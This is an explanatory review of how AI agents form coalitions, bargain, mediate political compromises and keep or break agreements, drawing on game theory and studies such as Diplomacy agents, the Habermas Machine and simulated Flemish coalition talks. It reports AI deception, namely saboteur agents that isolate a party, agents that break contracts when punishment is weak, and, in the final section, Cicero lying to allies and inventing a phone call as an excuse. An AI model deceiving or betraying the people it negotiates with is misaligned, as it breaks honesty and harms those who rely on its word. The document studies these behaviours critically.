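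The number of possible groupings also grows very quickly as parties are added. Two parties can only act together or apart. Three can group in five ways: all together, all apart, or in one of three pairs with the third party alone. Seven parties, as in Diplomacy, can group in 877 ways, and ten in 115,975. These counts, called Bell numbers, cover only who is with whom. The members of each group still have to agree on what to do and how to share the gains.

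### Groups that nobody wants to leave

Game theorists simplify the problem by studying hedonic games, in which each party cares only who is in its own group. *Maximizing the Egalitarian Welfare in Friends and Enemies Games* (2025) gives the standard definition, in which each party ranks all the groups it could belong to. An outcome is a partition, which puts every party in exactly one group, possibly a group of one. This model describes pupils choosing teammates for a school project fairly well, but it describes a parliament less well because opposition parties care a great deal about who governs.

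A partition of agents into groups is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather move to another group or be alone. Some games have no such partition. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) give an example in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*. A strong agent gets 0.85 alone and a weak one gets 0.25 alone, but together each gets about 0.32. The weak agent joins the strong one, the strong one leaves, and the weak one follows it again. The agents' preferences don't change during this cycle, and each move raises the payoff of the agent that makes it.

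The chase ends if the strong agent can turn the weak one away. Game theorists call a partition individually stable if any agent that would gain by moving would make someone in its new group worse off. Keeping the two agents apart meets this condition. Real coalitions usually have a similar right of refusal, since a party needs the agreement of the other members to join a government.

*Individual Rationality in Constrained Hedonic Games* (Fioravantes, Gahlawat and colleagues, 2026) studies a weaker condition, individual rationality, which requires only that nobody would rather be alone. A partition that fails this condition cannot be Nash-stable. The parties can always meet it by staying apart, unless a rule fixes the number of groups or their sizes.

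### Learned teams and talks with saboteurs

Researchers at DeepMind trained agents to form coalitions before language models could negotiate well. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020), each of five agents had a weight, usually near 6, and a team needed a total weight of at least 15 to win a prize. In each round, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the prize. If all the proposed members accepted, the game ended with that deal. If anyone refused, either a new round began or the game ended and nobody got anything.

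The agents learned through 500,000 practice games and then played with weights they had not seen. To judge their skill, the researchers replaced one agent in each group with a simple hand-written program. A learned agent won 20.3% of the prize on average, compared with 17.8% for a program that aimed for a share proportional to its weight and 18.5% for one that used Shapley values. Five agents splitting one prize cannot average more than 20% each, so the 20.3% must come from uneven sampling or a small error. The programs were also weak opponents, because they proposed a winning team at random instead of looking for the one whose members would accept the smallest share, and they refused half of the offers that exactly matched their own target.

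In most games, the agents' average winnings came close to their Shapley values, though nobody had programmed them to share in this way. An agent's Shapley value can differ from its share of the total weight. If the weights are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the lightest agent has 14% of the weight but a Shapley value of only 7%, because it cannot reach the 15 needed to win with only one partner. In games where power was very unequal, the strong agents got less than their Shapley values and the weak ones got more. The same pattern appeared when the researchers gave the agents the Shapley values, so the agents had not simply misjudged their own power.

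In another version, agents had to walk to a meeting place before they could form a team. The heaviest agent's share dropped sharply when it started farther away, because the others could make a deal before it arrived. A change in procedure can therefore reduce a party's bargaining power even if its votes stay the same. Every deal was binding, however, so Bachrach and colleagues tested how agents form coalitions but not whether they would stay in them.

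*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in negotiations among six parties over a project such as an airport. One party led the project and another funded it. The others included beneficiaries, opponents and groups that wanted restrictions on the project. The options on five issues allowed 720 possible deals, and each party had secret point values for those options. A deal passed if it met the minimum demands of at least five parties, including the leader and the funder, and about 55 deals did so. The parties spoke in turn, four times each, and then the leader made a final proposal.

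| Behaviour of the GPT-4 agents | Final proposals that passed |
|---|---|
| All six willing to compromise | 81% |
| Two greedy parties that would benefit | 65% |
| One greedy party that wanted restrictions | 57% |
| Greedy leader | 27% |
| Saboteur that chose its own victim | 63% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% |

Each setting had only about 20 runs, so only the drop with a greedy leader is clearly too large to be due to chance. The saboteurs also made the group's task harder. In the ordinary game, the leader could leave any one of four parties unsatisfied. But a saboteur gained from failure, so no deal would satisfy it, and the leader had to satisfy all the others.

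The researchers told the saboteur to isolate one party by proposing deals that that party would oppose and others might support. The tactic worked best when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the leader and the funder. The three then formed a powerful coalition, and the isolated party scored lower in the final deal. When the saboteur's proposals went against the majority, the other agents often ignored them and sided with one another.

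A weak member could also hurt the whole group. With the older GPT-3.5 as leader and GPT-4 in the other roles, the success rate was 50%. These results are out of date, since current models are far better than GPT-4 was in 2023. But the leader mattered partly because the rules allowed only the leader to make the final proposal. If that proposal was bad, the other agents could not rescue the talks, however skilled they were.

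### Do consistent choices keep groups together?

Guo and colleagues tested stability directly with six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all 2024 versions. The agents had to form groups to answer questions that needed mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. In each round, they considered whether to stay in their groups or move, and at most one moved. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move or after 30 rounds. The researchers ran 400 episodes with each of six methods.

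In one method, the researchers asked the agents only for their preference. In another, they told the agents to reason step by step. Their own method, Coalition-of-Thought, had five steps: list the members' skills, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate how well each group would do, estimate how much effort it would take to coordinate, and state a preference. They also tried taking a majority vote over several rounds of ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

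| Method | Stable outcomes | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 41.8% | 0.64 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 0.74 |
| Majority of several answers | 62.7% | 0.79 |
| Five-step procedure | 73.2% | 0.86 |

Guo and colleagues argue that consistency, the rate at which an agent gives the same answer when it faces the same choice again, matters more for stability than choosing well. An agent will stay in a mediocre group if it always prefers that group, but it will leave even a good one if its preferences keep changing. In one unstable episode, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same group.

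They support the argument with a formula. Suppose stability depends on 15 decisions, of which five are close. If an agent is consistent 86% of the time on the close decisions and 98% on the others, and consistent agents reach a stable partition 90% of the time, the chance of stability is at least

0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35

The observed rate of 73.2% is above this minimum, but rates as different as 40% and 95% would be too, so the result only weakly supports the theory. The experiments also can't separate consistency from good judgment, because the five-step procedure improved both and the two had a correlation above 0.99 across the methods. To separate them, researchers would need agents that are consistently wrong, and judging by its numbers, the study may have included some.

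### When it pays to stay apart

Guo and colleagues calculate a group's value by taking the best score among its members in each skill, averaging these scores and subtracting a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members share the result equally. In a worked example, three agents' scores in mathematics, facts and logic are (0.68, 0.30, 0.40), (0.40, 0.65, 0.30) and (0.30, 0.40, 0.76).

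| Group | Average of best scores | Cost | Value per member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Agent 2 alone | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Agent 3 alone | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agents 1 and 2 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

The published example includes only the last two rows. Its conclusion that the pair is worth more to its members than the group of three is correct, but it omits that agents 1 and 2 would each get about three times as much alone. The other two possible pairs are worth about 0.12 per member, so they are unstable for the same reason. The only Nash-stable partition in the example keeps all three agents apart.

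The same problem affects the experiments. With the six agents' published skill scores, the formula gives each agent between 0.51 and 0.57 alone, at most 0.19 in a pair, and even less in larger groups. The main reason is that the agents have similar skills, so a partner adds little to the group's value but takes half of it. Even if the formula deducted nothing for coordination, each agent would get at least 0.66 alone and at most 0.38 in a pair. Agents would also get more alone on questions that need only one skill. Every agent scores at least 0.55 in every skill, which would give it at least 0.40 alone, while each member of a pair with perfect scores would get only 0.32.

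By this formula, every stable episode should have ended with six separate agents, but the average group had 2.1 members. The experiment also tested a greedy method, in which each agent joined the group with the highest immediate value per member. If the agents could choose to be alone, this method should have produced a stable result every time, but its reported stability rate was 52.1%. Guo and colleagues present one episode as a success in which a GPT-4 agent gave up working alone to join two others, although by the formula its value fell from 0.57 to 0.04.

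Their stability test probably explains much of this. At the end of each episode, they asked the models whether they would prefer any other group, repeating each question three times and taking the majority answer. The 73.2% measures how often the agents expressed no wish to move, not how often moving would have been a mistake. The prompt presented each choice as between a current and a candidate coalition, which may have made the models more likely to overlook the option of working alone.

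An agent's stated wishes still matter, since people also leave groups based on their beliefs rather than a formula. The agents may have been right to form groups if the formula describes the task poorly. But in that case, the formula's values are not evidence that the agents understood their interests, and the theorems that rely on those values have little bearing on the experiment.

Other figures in the study are also hard to reconcile. A percentage of 400 episodes must be a multiple of 0.25, so rates of 58.4% and 52.1% are possible only if the researchers left out some episodes or averaged in another way. They also report that an agent's values for two different groups are either equal or at least 0.08 apart, but the first GPT-4 agent's values for pairing with the second and third agents differ by only about 0.003. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports the same improvement of 14.8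 percentage points from the five-step procedure, but for games with 4, 8 and 16 agents instead of six. The three percentages deserve little weight until somebody repeats the experiment with values calculated separately from the models' answers.

The idea that erratic agents make bad partners follows from what stability means, so it does not depend on those percentages. But consistency isn't enough for stability, since the strong and weak agents in the earlier example would chase each other forever even with perfectly consistent preferences.

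Adding more agents could make the problem worse. Guo and colleagues report that stability with the five-step procedure fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten. The average number of rounds rose from 7.2 to 28.3, close to the limit of 30, so some of the larger groups may simply have run out of rounds.

### Dropping a partner

Newer models may have good reasons to work alone. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.932 on its own across 32 tasks, but its Shapley value in a pair with a much smaller model was only 0.668. Comparing these two numbers exaggerates the disadvantage of working together, because the Shapley value divides credit for one joint result. If scores cannot go above 1, two capable agents can't both keep their solo scores. The paper's collaboration tax is a better measure because it applies only when a pair does worse than its better member would alone.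 Such a pair has no surplus to bargain over, so a skilled agent should decline to join.

Studies in which agents can change partners provide only limited evidence about stability. In *NomicLaw* (2025), language models proposed rules and voted on them, and they switched their votes in 58% of rounds on average. Groups that mixed different models switched more often. But switching isn't necessarily betrayal, because a voter may prefer a new proposal. *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which eight agents can drop a neighbour or connect with a stranger after each round. However, it used small models such as Phi-3 mini, which are a poor guide to how today's best models would treat a partner.

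### Majority votes and vetoes

The rule for accepting a deal can matter as much as the agents' skill. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) used copies of one model to represent three groups. One representative chose a single final proposal, and then all three voted. If the proposal failed, each group got a fallback payoff. GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had two versions of the earlier messages, which made 24 votes under each rule. Every game included one plan that would have left all three groups better off.

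Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 proposals passed, and each left one group worse off than under the fallback. When all three groups had to agree, only two proposals passed, and both helped everyone. Requiring unanimity protected the weakest group mostly by preventing deals.

A second experiment traced the failures to the proposals. This time the model was Qwen3-Next-80B, and every deal needed all three votes. In one game, the representatives had four plans to choose from:

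| Plan | A (proposer) | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's request | 51 | 58 | 60 | 169 |
| A's offer | 77 | 33 | 71 | 181 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 | 154 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 125 |

A demanded 77 points. B voted against the offer, and all three groups got the fallback, so A gained nothing. A could see everyone's payoffs and knew that it needed B's vote. If it had proposed the other compromise, it would probably have gained 16 points.

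This mistake was common. Plans that helped everyone passed in only 6 of 60 games. When the proposer also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, which was still no better than picking at random, since half of the plans helped everyone. Across both versions, the voters approved all 37 proposals that helped all three groups, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. In every game, that group had already asked for a plan that would have helped everyone.

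Ali tested models well behind the best of 2026, and a stronger model might predict the veto. Under majority rule, though, that ability could make the outcome worse for the group left out, because a proposer who needs only one partner can win that partner's vote with a deal that harms the third group.

A single final offer also gives the proposer unusual power. In experiments with people, *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) found that the first proposer's share fell as the number of possible rounds rose from one to three, averaging less than half of the prize with three rounds. Players may also share more as they gain experience. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), which labelled players as human or AI, agreements that included all three players became more common as the rounds went on. AI agents might also share more if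 the excluded party could make a counteroffer, but Ali's games did not allow one after the final proposal.

### Stable coalitions can be unfair or wasteful

The four plans also show why a stable coalition can be unfair. Under majority rule, A's offer would have passed with the votes of A and C. Both prefer it to each of the other plans, so no majority would abandon it, even though it leaves B worse off than the fallback would. B's request is much fairer, but A and C could both gain by switching to A's offer.

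The unfair plan also has the highest total. If payoffs could be transferred like money, A and C could give up 29 points between them to raise B from 33 to 62, leaving A with 55 and C with 64. All three would then do better than under B's request. A and C have a reason to make this transfer when everyone has a veto, but when two votes are enough, they can pass the plan without B and keep the 29 points.

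Stability can also conflict with performance. In Guo, Wu and Yiu's experiment, all-Claude groups were stable more often than mixed groups (81.2% compared with 73.2%) but answered fewer questions correctly (74% compared with 81%). These figures share the study's other problems, but the conflict is familiar. Members with different skills have more to offer one another but also more to disagree about, so members who think alike may find it easier to stay together.

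## Can AI help political parties and divided groups reach agreement?

Suppose an election leaves no party with a majority, and three parties start talks about governing together. AI could play three roles in these talks. Researchers could simulate the talks, with one agent playing each party, to predict the result. A party could have an agent bargain on its behalf. Or all three parties could use an AI mediator to suggest texts they might all accept. A system that does well in one role may do badly in another. A simulation should behave like the real parties, even where they bargain badly, while a representative should get its party favourable terms and a mediator should find terms that everyone can accept without favouring anyone.

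### Simulating coalition talks

Parties publish manifestos before an election and, if they form a government together, usually a coalition agreement after it. Researchers can compare the two to see which promises reached the agreement. For *Modelling Political Coalition Negotiations Using LLM-based Agents*, Moghimifar, Li and colleagues (2024) built POLCA, a dataset with about 18,800 manifesto statements from twelve parties that formed governments in six European countries between 2011 and 2013. GPT-4 compared each statement with the coalition agreement and judged about 13% to be included, 45% partly included and 41% left out. No human experts checked these labels.

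In each simulation, two agents represented the two governing parties and discussed the statements one at a time, for at most three rounds each. An agent could support a statement, oppose it, propose a new wording or give way on another statement in exchange. The researchers scored the predictions with an F-score averaged over the three labels, where 100 is perfect. Answering "partly included" every time would score about 21.

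With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date, the negotiating agents averaged 46.5 across the twelve parties. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 whether each statement would end up in the agreement, without any negotiation, the average was 45.7. The negotiating agents did better for seven parties and worse for five. The simulated bargaining therefore added little or nothing to the predictions, even though the agents received feedback on how closely their results matched the real agreement, which should have helped them. Some scores for different methods are identical to two decimal places, so the published table may contain copying errors.

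*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) describes a more elaborate simulation of the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Its agents represent the Flemish nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld. Ordinary chatbots make poor partisans because they are trained to be neutral and agreeable, so the researchers trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 for each party. Each version first learned to answer questions in its party's voice, and then to prefer those answers to opposing or non-committal ones. During the simulated talks, each agent also looked up relevant passages in its party's manifesto.

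N-VA's model also acted as formateur, the person who leads coalition talks and drafts the agreement. It was instructed to be a neutral broker and was given figures for each party's voting power. It revised its draft over four rounds in each of 22 policy areas. Another model then traced every clause of the final text to its origin and checked whether the clause appeared in the real 2019 agreement. The table combines three runs of the simulation.

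| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses | In the real agreement | Partly in it | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifesto promise, intact | 43.7% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Manifesto promise, weakened | 13.7% | 4.5% | 42.3% | 53.2% |
| Combination of several promises | 13.7% | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| An agent's opening position, but no manifesto | 6.8% | 5.6% | 35.2% | 59.2% |
| Invented during the talks | 22.1% | 4.0% | 20.7% | 75.4% |
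| All clauses | 100% | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |

The simulated agreement scored 0.278 out of 1, where a full match counts as 1 and a partial match as a half. It scored highest on education (0.491) and lowest on finance and the budget (0.147). Many of the clauses graded as absent from the real agreement contained invented details, such as a target of spending 1.15% of national product on education. A few contradicted the real agreement, but the grading counted these as absent too.

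Van Mulders and colleagues also measured each party's influence, giving it 3 points for each intact promise, 2 for each weakened one and 1 for each contribution to a combined clause. N-VA got 40.0% of the points with 50.0% of the coalition's seats, CD&V got 31.8% with 27.1%, and Open Vld got 28.2% with 22.9%. The order was the same in all three runs. N-VA's lead is consistent with its size, but its model also wrote the drafts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having more seats from the effect of drafting.

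### Does a match show skill at bargaining?

An agent could match much of a real agreement just by repeating its party's manifesto. To test this, researchers could skip the talks, submit the manifestos unedited and count the matches. Van Mulders and colleagues left comparisons with simpler systems to future work, but POLCA gives a rough idea of what such a test would find. In its six countries, about 59% of the governing parties' promises were at least partly in the real agreement, compared with 45.8% of the clauses in the Flemish simulation. The countries, grading models and ways of dividing up the text differ, so the gap itself means little, but the figures suggest that copying could produce as good a match as negotiating did.

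Combined clauses matched the real agreement slightly more often than intact promises did, which is the best sign that negotiation added something. However, combined clauses cover subjects that several parties wrote about, which probably made those subjects likely to appear in any agreement. The poor score on the budget also counts against bargaining skill, because the division of money is the outcome that parties' manifestos are least likely to settle in advance. The 2019 agreement may even have been in Gemma 3's original training data, since it had been public for years.

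Even if a simulation reproduced the real agreement perfectly, that would show that it is realistic but not that its agents negotiate well. If CD&V's negotiators gave away more than they had to in 2019, a better negotiator would have reached a different agreement. To measure skill, researchers could keep the manifestos and seats fixed, give one party a stronger agent and see whether that party's influence rises. Anthropic compared two models this way in Project Deal. Even without passing such a test, a simulation can help party staff see, before the real talks begin, which promises are likely to clash.

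An agent that represents a party also has to know which promises the party would trade away and at what point it would rather go into opposition, and no manifesto contains this information. Agents that represent ordinary citizens face the same difficulty. *Habermolt* (2026), a paper on delegating deliberation to AI representatives, points out that AI mediators save work for organisers but not for participants, who still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. An AI representative could save participants that time, but the group might then agree on a text that few of its members had thought about, based on a picture of their preferences as rough as the one the agents in Project Swap got from a five-minute chat.

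### Drafting compromises until a majority agrees

A mediator can work from positions that people state for themselves. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) treats every possible text as a point in a space where similar texts lie close together. Each member of a group has an ideal text, and the status quo stays in force if nothing passes. In the simplest version, a member votes for a proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. If the proposal doesn't win a majority, the mediator drafts a compromise and the members vote again.

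Suppose five members have to set a local tax. Their ideal rates are 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10, and the current rate is 0. If somebody proposes 10, only the members who want 6 and 10 vote yes. The member who wants 4 votes no because 4 is closer to the current rate than to the proposal. In the simplified procedure used by the online *Coalition Formation Demo*, a mediator then picks two members, say those who want 4 and 10, and proposes the midpoint, 7. The member who wants 4 is 3 away from this proposal and 4 away from the current rate, so votes yes, which makes a majority of three.

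| Proposal | Members in favour, by ideal | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6, 10 | 2 |
| 7 | 4, 6, 10 | 3 |
| 5 | 3, 4, 6, 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 4, 6, 10 | 5 |

Everyone in the winning coalition prefers 7 to the current rate. But any other rate above 0 and below 8 would also have won a majority, and the procedure stops at the first rate that wins one. In a direct vote, 7 would lose to 4, which nobody proposed, because the members who want 1, 3 and 4 would all choose 4.

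The full procedure builds coalitions step by step. It extends *United for change*, an earlier model by Edith Elkind and colleagues that did not specify where compromises come from. Each member starts alone. The mediator picks a coalition and the one closest to it, then suggests a text between their positions, nearer to that of the larger coalition. The members who approve form a new coalition around that text. If the mediator starts with the member who wants 10, that member joins the one who wants 6 at a rate of 8, and the pair then wins over the member who wants 4 at about 6.7. If the mediator starts with the members who want 3 and 4, they join at 3.5 and can then win over the member who wants 6 at about 4.3. Both coalitions have a majority, and the tax differs only because the mediator approached the members in a different order.

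For real texts, software first converts each sentence into a list of 512 numbers that represents its meaning, so it can measure the distance between sentences. Briman and colleagues tested this with simulated members whose ideals were sentences of up to 15 words about dealing with global warming. GPT-3.5 wrote ten possible compromises between two coalitions' sentences, and the program chose the one closest to the weighted average of the two. With the best prompt, reaching a majority took 4.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when the model wrote only one draft each time and 41.8 when it wrote random sentences.

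The process succeeded partly because the simulated members voted by the same measure of distance that the program used to choose drafts. A real person might reject a sentence over one word that barely changes that distance. The process failed to finish in some runs where members voted strictly by distance and a coalition could move only if enough of its members approved.

The mediator also has to know every member's true ideal, which gives members a reason to exaggerate. If the member who wants 10 claims to want 11.8, the midpoint with 4 rises from 7 to 7.9. The other two members of the majority would still vote for it, so the member who exaggerated gets a result closer to 10. Briman and colleagues list this kind of misreporting as a problem for future work.

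### The Habermas Machine

The largest of these mediation experiments used real people. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested a system, built at Google DeepMind, that drafts statements for small groups to endorse. The system is called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people will reach agreement if they deliberate under ideal conditions. Across all the paper's experiments, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom took part.

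Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The members never spoke to one another. Each wrote a short opinion in private, and one language model drafted many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combined the predicted rankings as in an election to select the best ones. The members then ranked these drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements for another vote.

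The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups, each with one extra member who was trained to mediate and promised a bonus for each winning statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers took length into account. The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison left out the round of criticism, so the result does not show how the system would compare with an experienced diplomat who can ask questions.

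Outside judges rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the article's summary lists perceived fairness among the machine's advantages.

The process also brought people's opinions closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight percentage points. One person switching to the majority in a group of five widens that gap by 40 points, so the average effect was roughly one extra person changing sides in every five groups. Agreement did not increase when participants read and rated one another's opinions without a group statement. But it seemed to increase similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from having a good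 joint text, whoever writes it.

In a further trial, 200 people chosen to be representative of the British population met online for three weekly sessions in 2023. Tessler and colleagues found some evidence that participants' views shifted together on five of the nine questions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, while views on Brexit did not change.

Critics have objected more to the goal of consensus than to these figures. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), a 2025 article by Volpe argued that optimising for consensus can conflict with citizens' freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the aim of deliberation. Palomo Hernández argued that choosing the training data, the target to optimise and the way to combine opinions each builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández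 and Oleart also warned that technical fixes of this kind can take the politics out of public decisions.

 BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* likewise called for AI that strengthens the human and relational side of deliberation.

The 2024 article partly anticipated the objection about consensus, noting that members may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, not because they all agree. Some of the same researchers took up the other concerns in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They accept that people who never meet may not develop trust or empathy, without which a policy may fail in practice. They suggest that a human facilitator could use the system to write first drafts, then edit them before showing them to the group. They also warn that seeking wide endorsement in very large groups might produce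 short, bland statements.

One proposal for large groups works in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would find a common statement for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, and finally for all ten clusters together. Working in stages makes the process easier to inspect, but the result can depend on who sits with whom. If every stage followed its majority, a view held by six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters would prevail with the support of only 216 of the 1,000 residents.

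Coalition talks would be a harder test than any of these. The participants in the experiments had no offices or budgets to lose, and their statements were not binding. The system also handled one question at a time, so it could not find the trades that often make a coalition possible, such as one party giving way on taxes and another on schools.

### How a mediator can favour one side

A mediator can bias a result without misrepresenting anyone. In the tax example, it can propose a rate of 1 or 7, and a majority will accept either. This is agenda power, the influence that comes from choosing which proposal people decide on.

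Language models may have such tilts even when nobody intends them. In early tests for *Digital Pantheon*, a formateur without party training favoured moderate parties, even though it had been given each party's voting power. Van Mulders and colleagues also cite PoliCon, a set of 2,225 European Parliament records on which models without party training favoured the dominant parties. The direction of the tilt therefore seems to depend on the setting, which makes it hard to correct with a general instruction to be neutral.

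The Habermas Machine could treat people unfairly when it writes the drafts, predicts how people will rank them or combines the rankings. The only rule about variety among the drafts was that no two should be the same. If no draft reflects a minority's view, the winning draft won't either, however fairly the rankings are combined. Tessler and colleagues add that predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or express themselves less clearly. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions.

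The 2024 experiments included some tests for bias. The researchers used software to place each opinion and statement on a scale from one side of the question to the other. People with the minority view made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the criticisms gave them more than a proportional say. Groups whose statements leaned towards one side were not significantly more likely to move that way. But the scale accounted for only 41% of the variation in the positions people reported, so it could have missed a subtle tilt in wording.

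Several other tests would be practical:

- Participants rank all the drafts themselves, and researchers compare the accuracy of the system's predictions for different social groups.
- Researchers run the system on a group with three supporters and two opponents, then on a matched group with the sides reversed, and check whether the minority gets the same weight both times.
- They repeat the process with the same opinions but a different order of approaches or different seating. If the results vary widely, the procedure is deciding more than the members are.
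- Members vote directly between the final text and some of the rejected drafts, which would reveal a case like the tax of 7 that loses to 4.

An AI mediator that appears unbiased on average across many questions could still favor one side on a few. A party that had chosen or trained the mediator would gain most by influencing the few clauses it cared about, such as a tax rate or control of a ministry, so testers would need to examine those clauses separately.

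## Do AI agents keep their agreements, and do they side with one another?

Winning a majority for a text does not guarantee that anyone will carry it out. No court will force a party to vote for its partner's budget, and nobody enforces promises in the game Diplomacy. Without enforcement, a promise is believable only if the promiser would lose more than it gained by breaking it.

### When is a promise believable?

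Suppose two councils promise each month to lend each other repair crews. If both keep the promise, each gains 3 points that month. If only one sends a crew, it gets nothing and the other gains 5. If neither does, each gains 1. Each month taken alone is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a council gains more by breaking its promise, whatever the other does.

The promise can still hold if the arrangement has no fixed end and each council would stop helping for good after one betrayal. Let R be the gain from cooperation (3), T the gain from betrayal (5) and P the gain when both betray (1). Let d be what a point next month is worth today. It is below 1, and it falls if a council is impatient or the arrangement might end. Keeping the promise for ever is worth R/(1 − d), while betrayal is worth T + dP/(1 − d). Keeping it is at least as good if

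d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With these numbers, keeping the promise is worth at least as much as betrayal only if d is at least one half. If d is 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15 and betrayal is worth 9. If d is 0.2, keeping it is worth 3.75 and betrayal is worth 5.25.

Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Never helping each other is also stable, because neither council would gain by being the only one to send a crew. The theory of repeated games identifies which outcomes players can sustain, but not which one they will reach, as Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) point out in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. A known final month also weakens the promise, as the last turn did in Cicero's league games.

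AI agents make punishment less certain because their principals can replace or rename them. Suppose a council renames its agent after a betrayal, and the other side recognises it with probability q. If the other side doesn't recognise the agent, cooperation resumes as before. The minimum d becomes (T − R) / (T − R + q(R − P)), which is 1/(1 + q) in this example.

| Chance of recognising the betrayer | 100% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
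|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum d | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | no value below 1 is enough |

Resetting an agent's memory matters most when that agent has been betrayed, because it cannot punish a betrayal it has forgotten unless its principal keeps a record.

Copying an agent can make its promises more or less believable. If thousands of copies trade under one name, a single betrayal could drive away partners from all of them, so each has more to lose. If every copy has its own name, a principal can ruin one copy's reputation and still use the others. A counterpart with access to the same model could also rehearse the negotiation many times and learn which temptations make the agent break its word. Two copies certain to choose alike could only get 3 each or 1 each, so they would need no patience to cooperate. But in Perrault and Wilder's simulation, only some models favoured their own copies.

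### Signing and breaking contracts

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), mostly at DeepMind, studied punishment in Diplomacy. They took agents that played without messages and let them sign contracts covering the next turn. Two agents could agree not to attack each other in one version, and agreed on every move both would make in the other. The agents simulated what might happen under a contract before accepting it, and the researchers used Nash's bargaining solution as their guide to a good deal.

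Agents that could sign binding contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when the contracts covered every move, and up to 56% more often when they were peace contracts. The researchers then allowed some agents to break their contracts. The more sophisticated type of cheat assumed that its partner would keep the contract and chose its own best move accordingly. It won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

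Two kinds of defence reduced this advantage. Some agents refused to make contracts with a cheat for the rest of the game. Others punished the cheat by choosing moves that maximised their own chance of winning minus the cheat's chance. When punishers were the majority, they won more often than the cheats.

The researchers also built a cheating agent that kept its contracts until it could gain a lot immediately by breaking one and the other players were too weak to retaliate effectively. They tuned the thresholds for gain and weakness in games against six punishers.

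| Result for the tuned cheat | Peace contracts | Contracts on every move |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it turned to cheating | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a breach | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Wins in games with a breach | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Overall advantage in wins over a punisher | 1.7% | 1.0% |

The cheat's overall advantage is tiny. If every game had one winner, the cheat would win about 14.5% of games with peace contracts, and each punisher about 14.2%. The cheat waited to betray its rivals until they were weak, when it would often have won anyway, so the 53% figure is not evidence that betrayal wins games.

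Punishment therefore made an agent keep nearly all its contracts even though its only aim was to win. But punishing others sets an agent back, so each has some reason to leave it to others. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishers was only close to stable, whereas simple repeated games can have fully stable cooperation. The contracts in their study listed exact moves, so the agents could always tell whether another agent had broken one. In Duffy and colleagues' games, by contrast, a strict punisher might have mistaken a badly written support order for a betrayal.

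### The dispute over Cicero

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, made its promises in ordinary English. Meta's researchers described it as "largely honest and helpful" and claimed that it would "never intentionally backstab" its allies. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed both claims with examples from game transcripts and other published exchanges:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack.
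- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep an area free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- Playing Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to betray it.
- After a ten-minute breakdown, it told a player that it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

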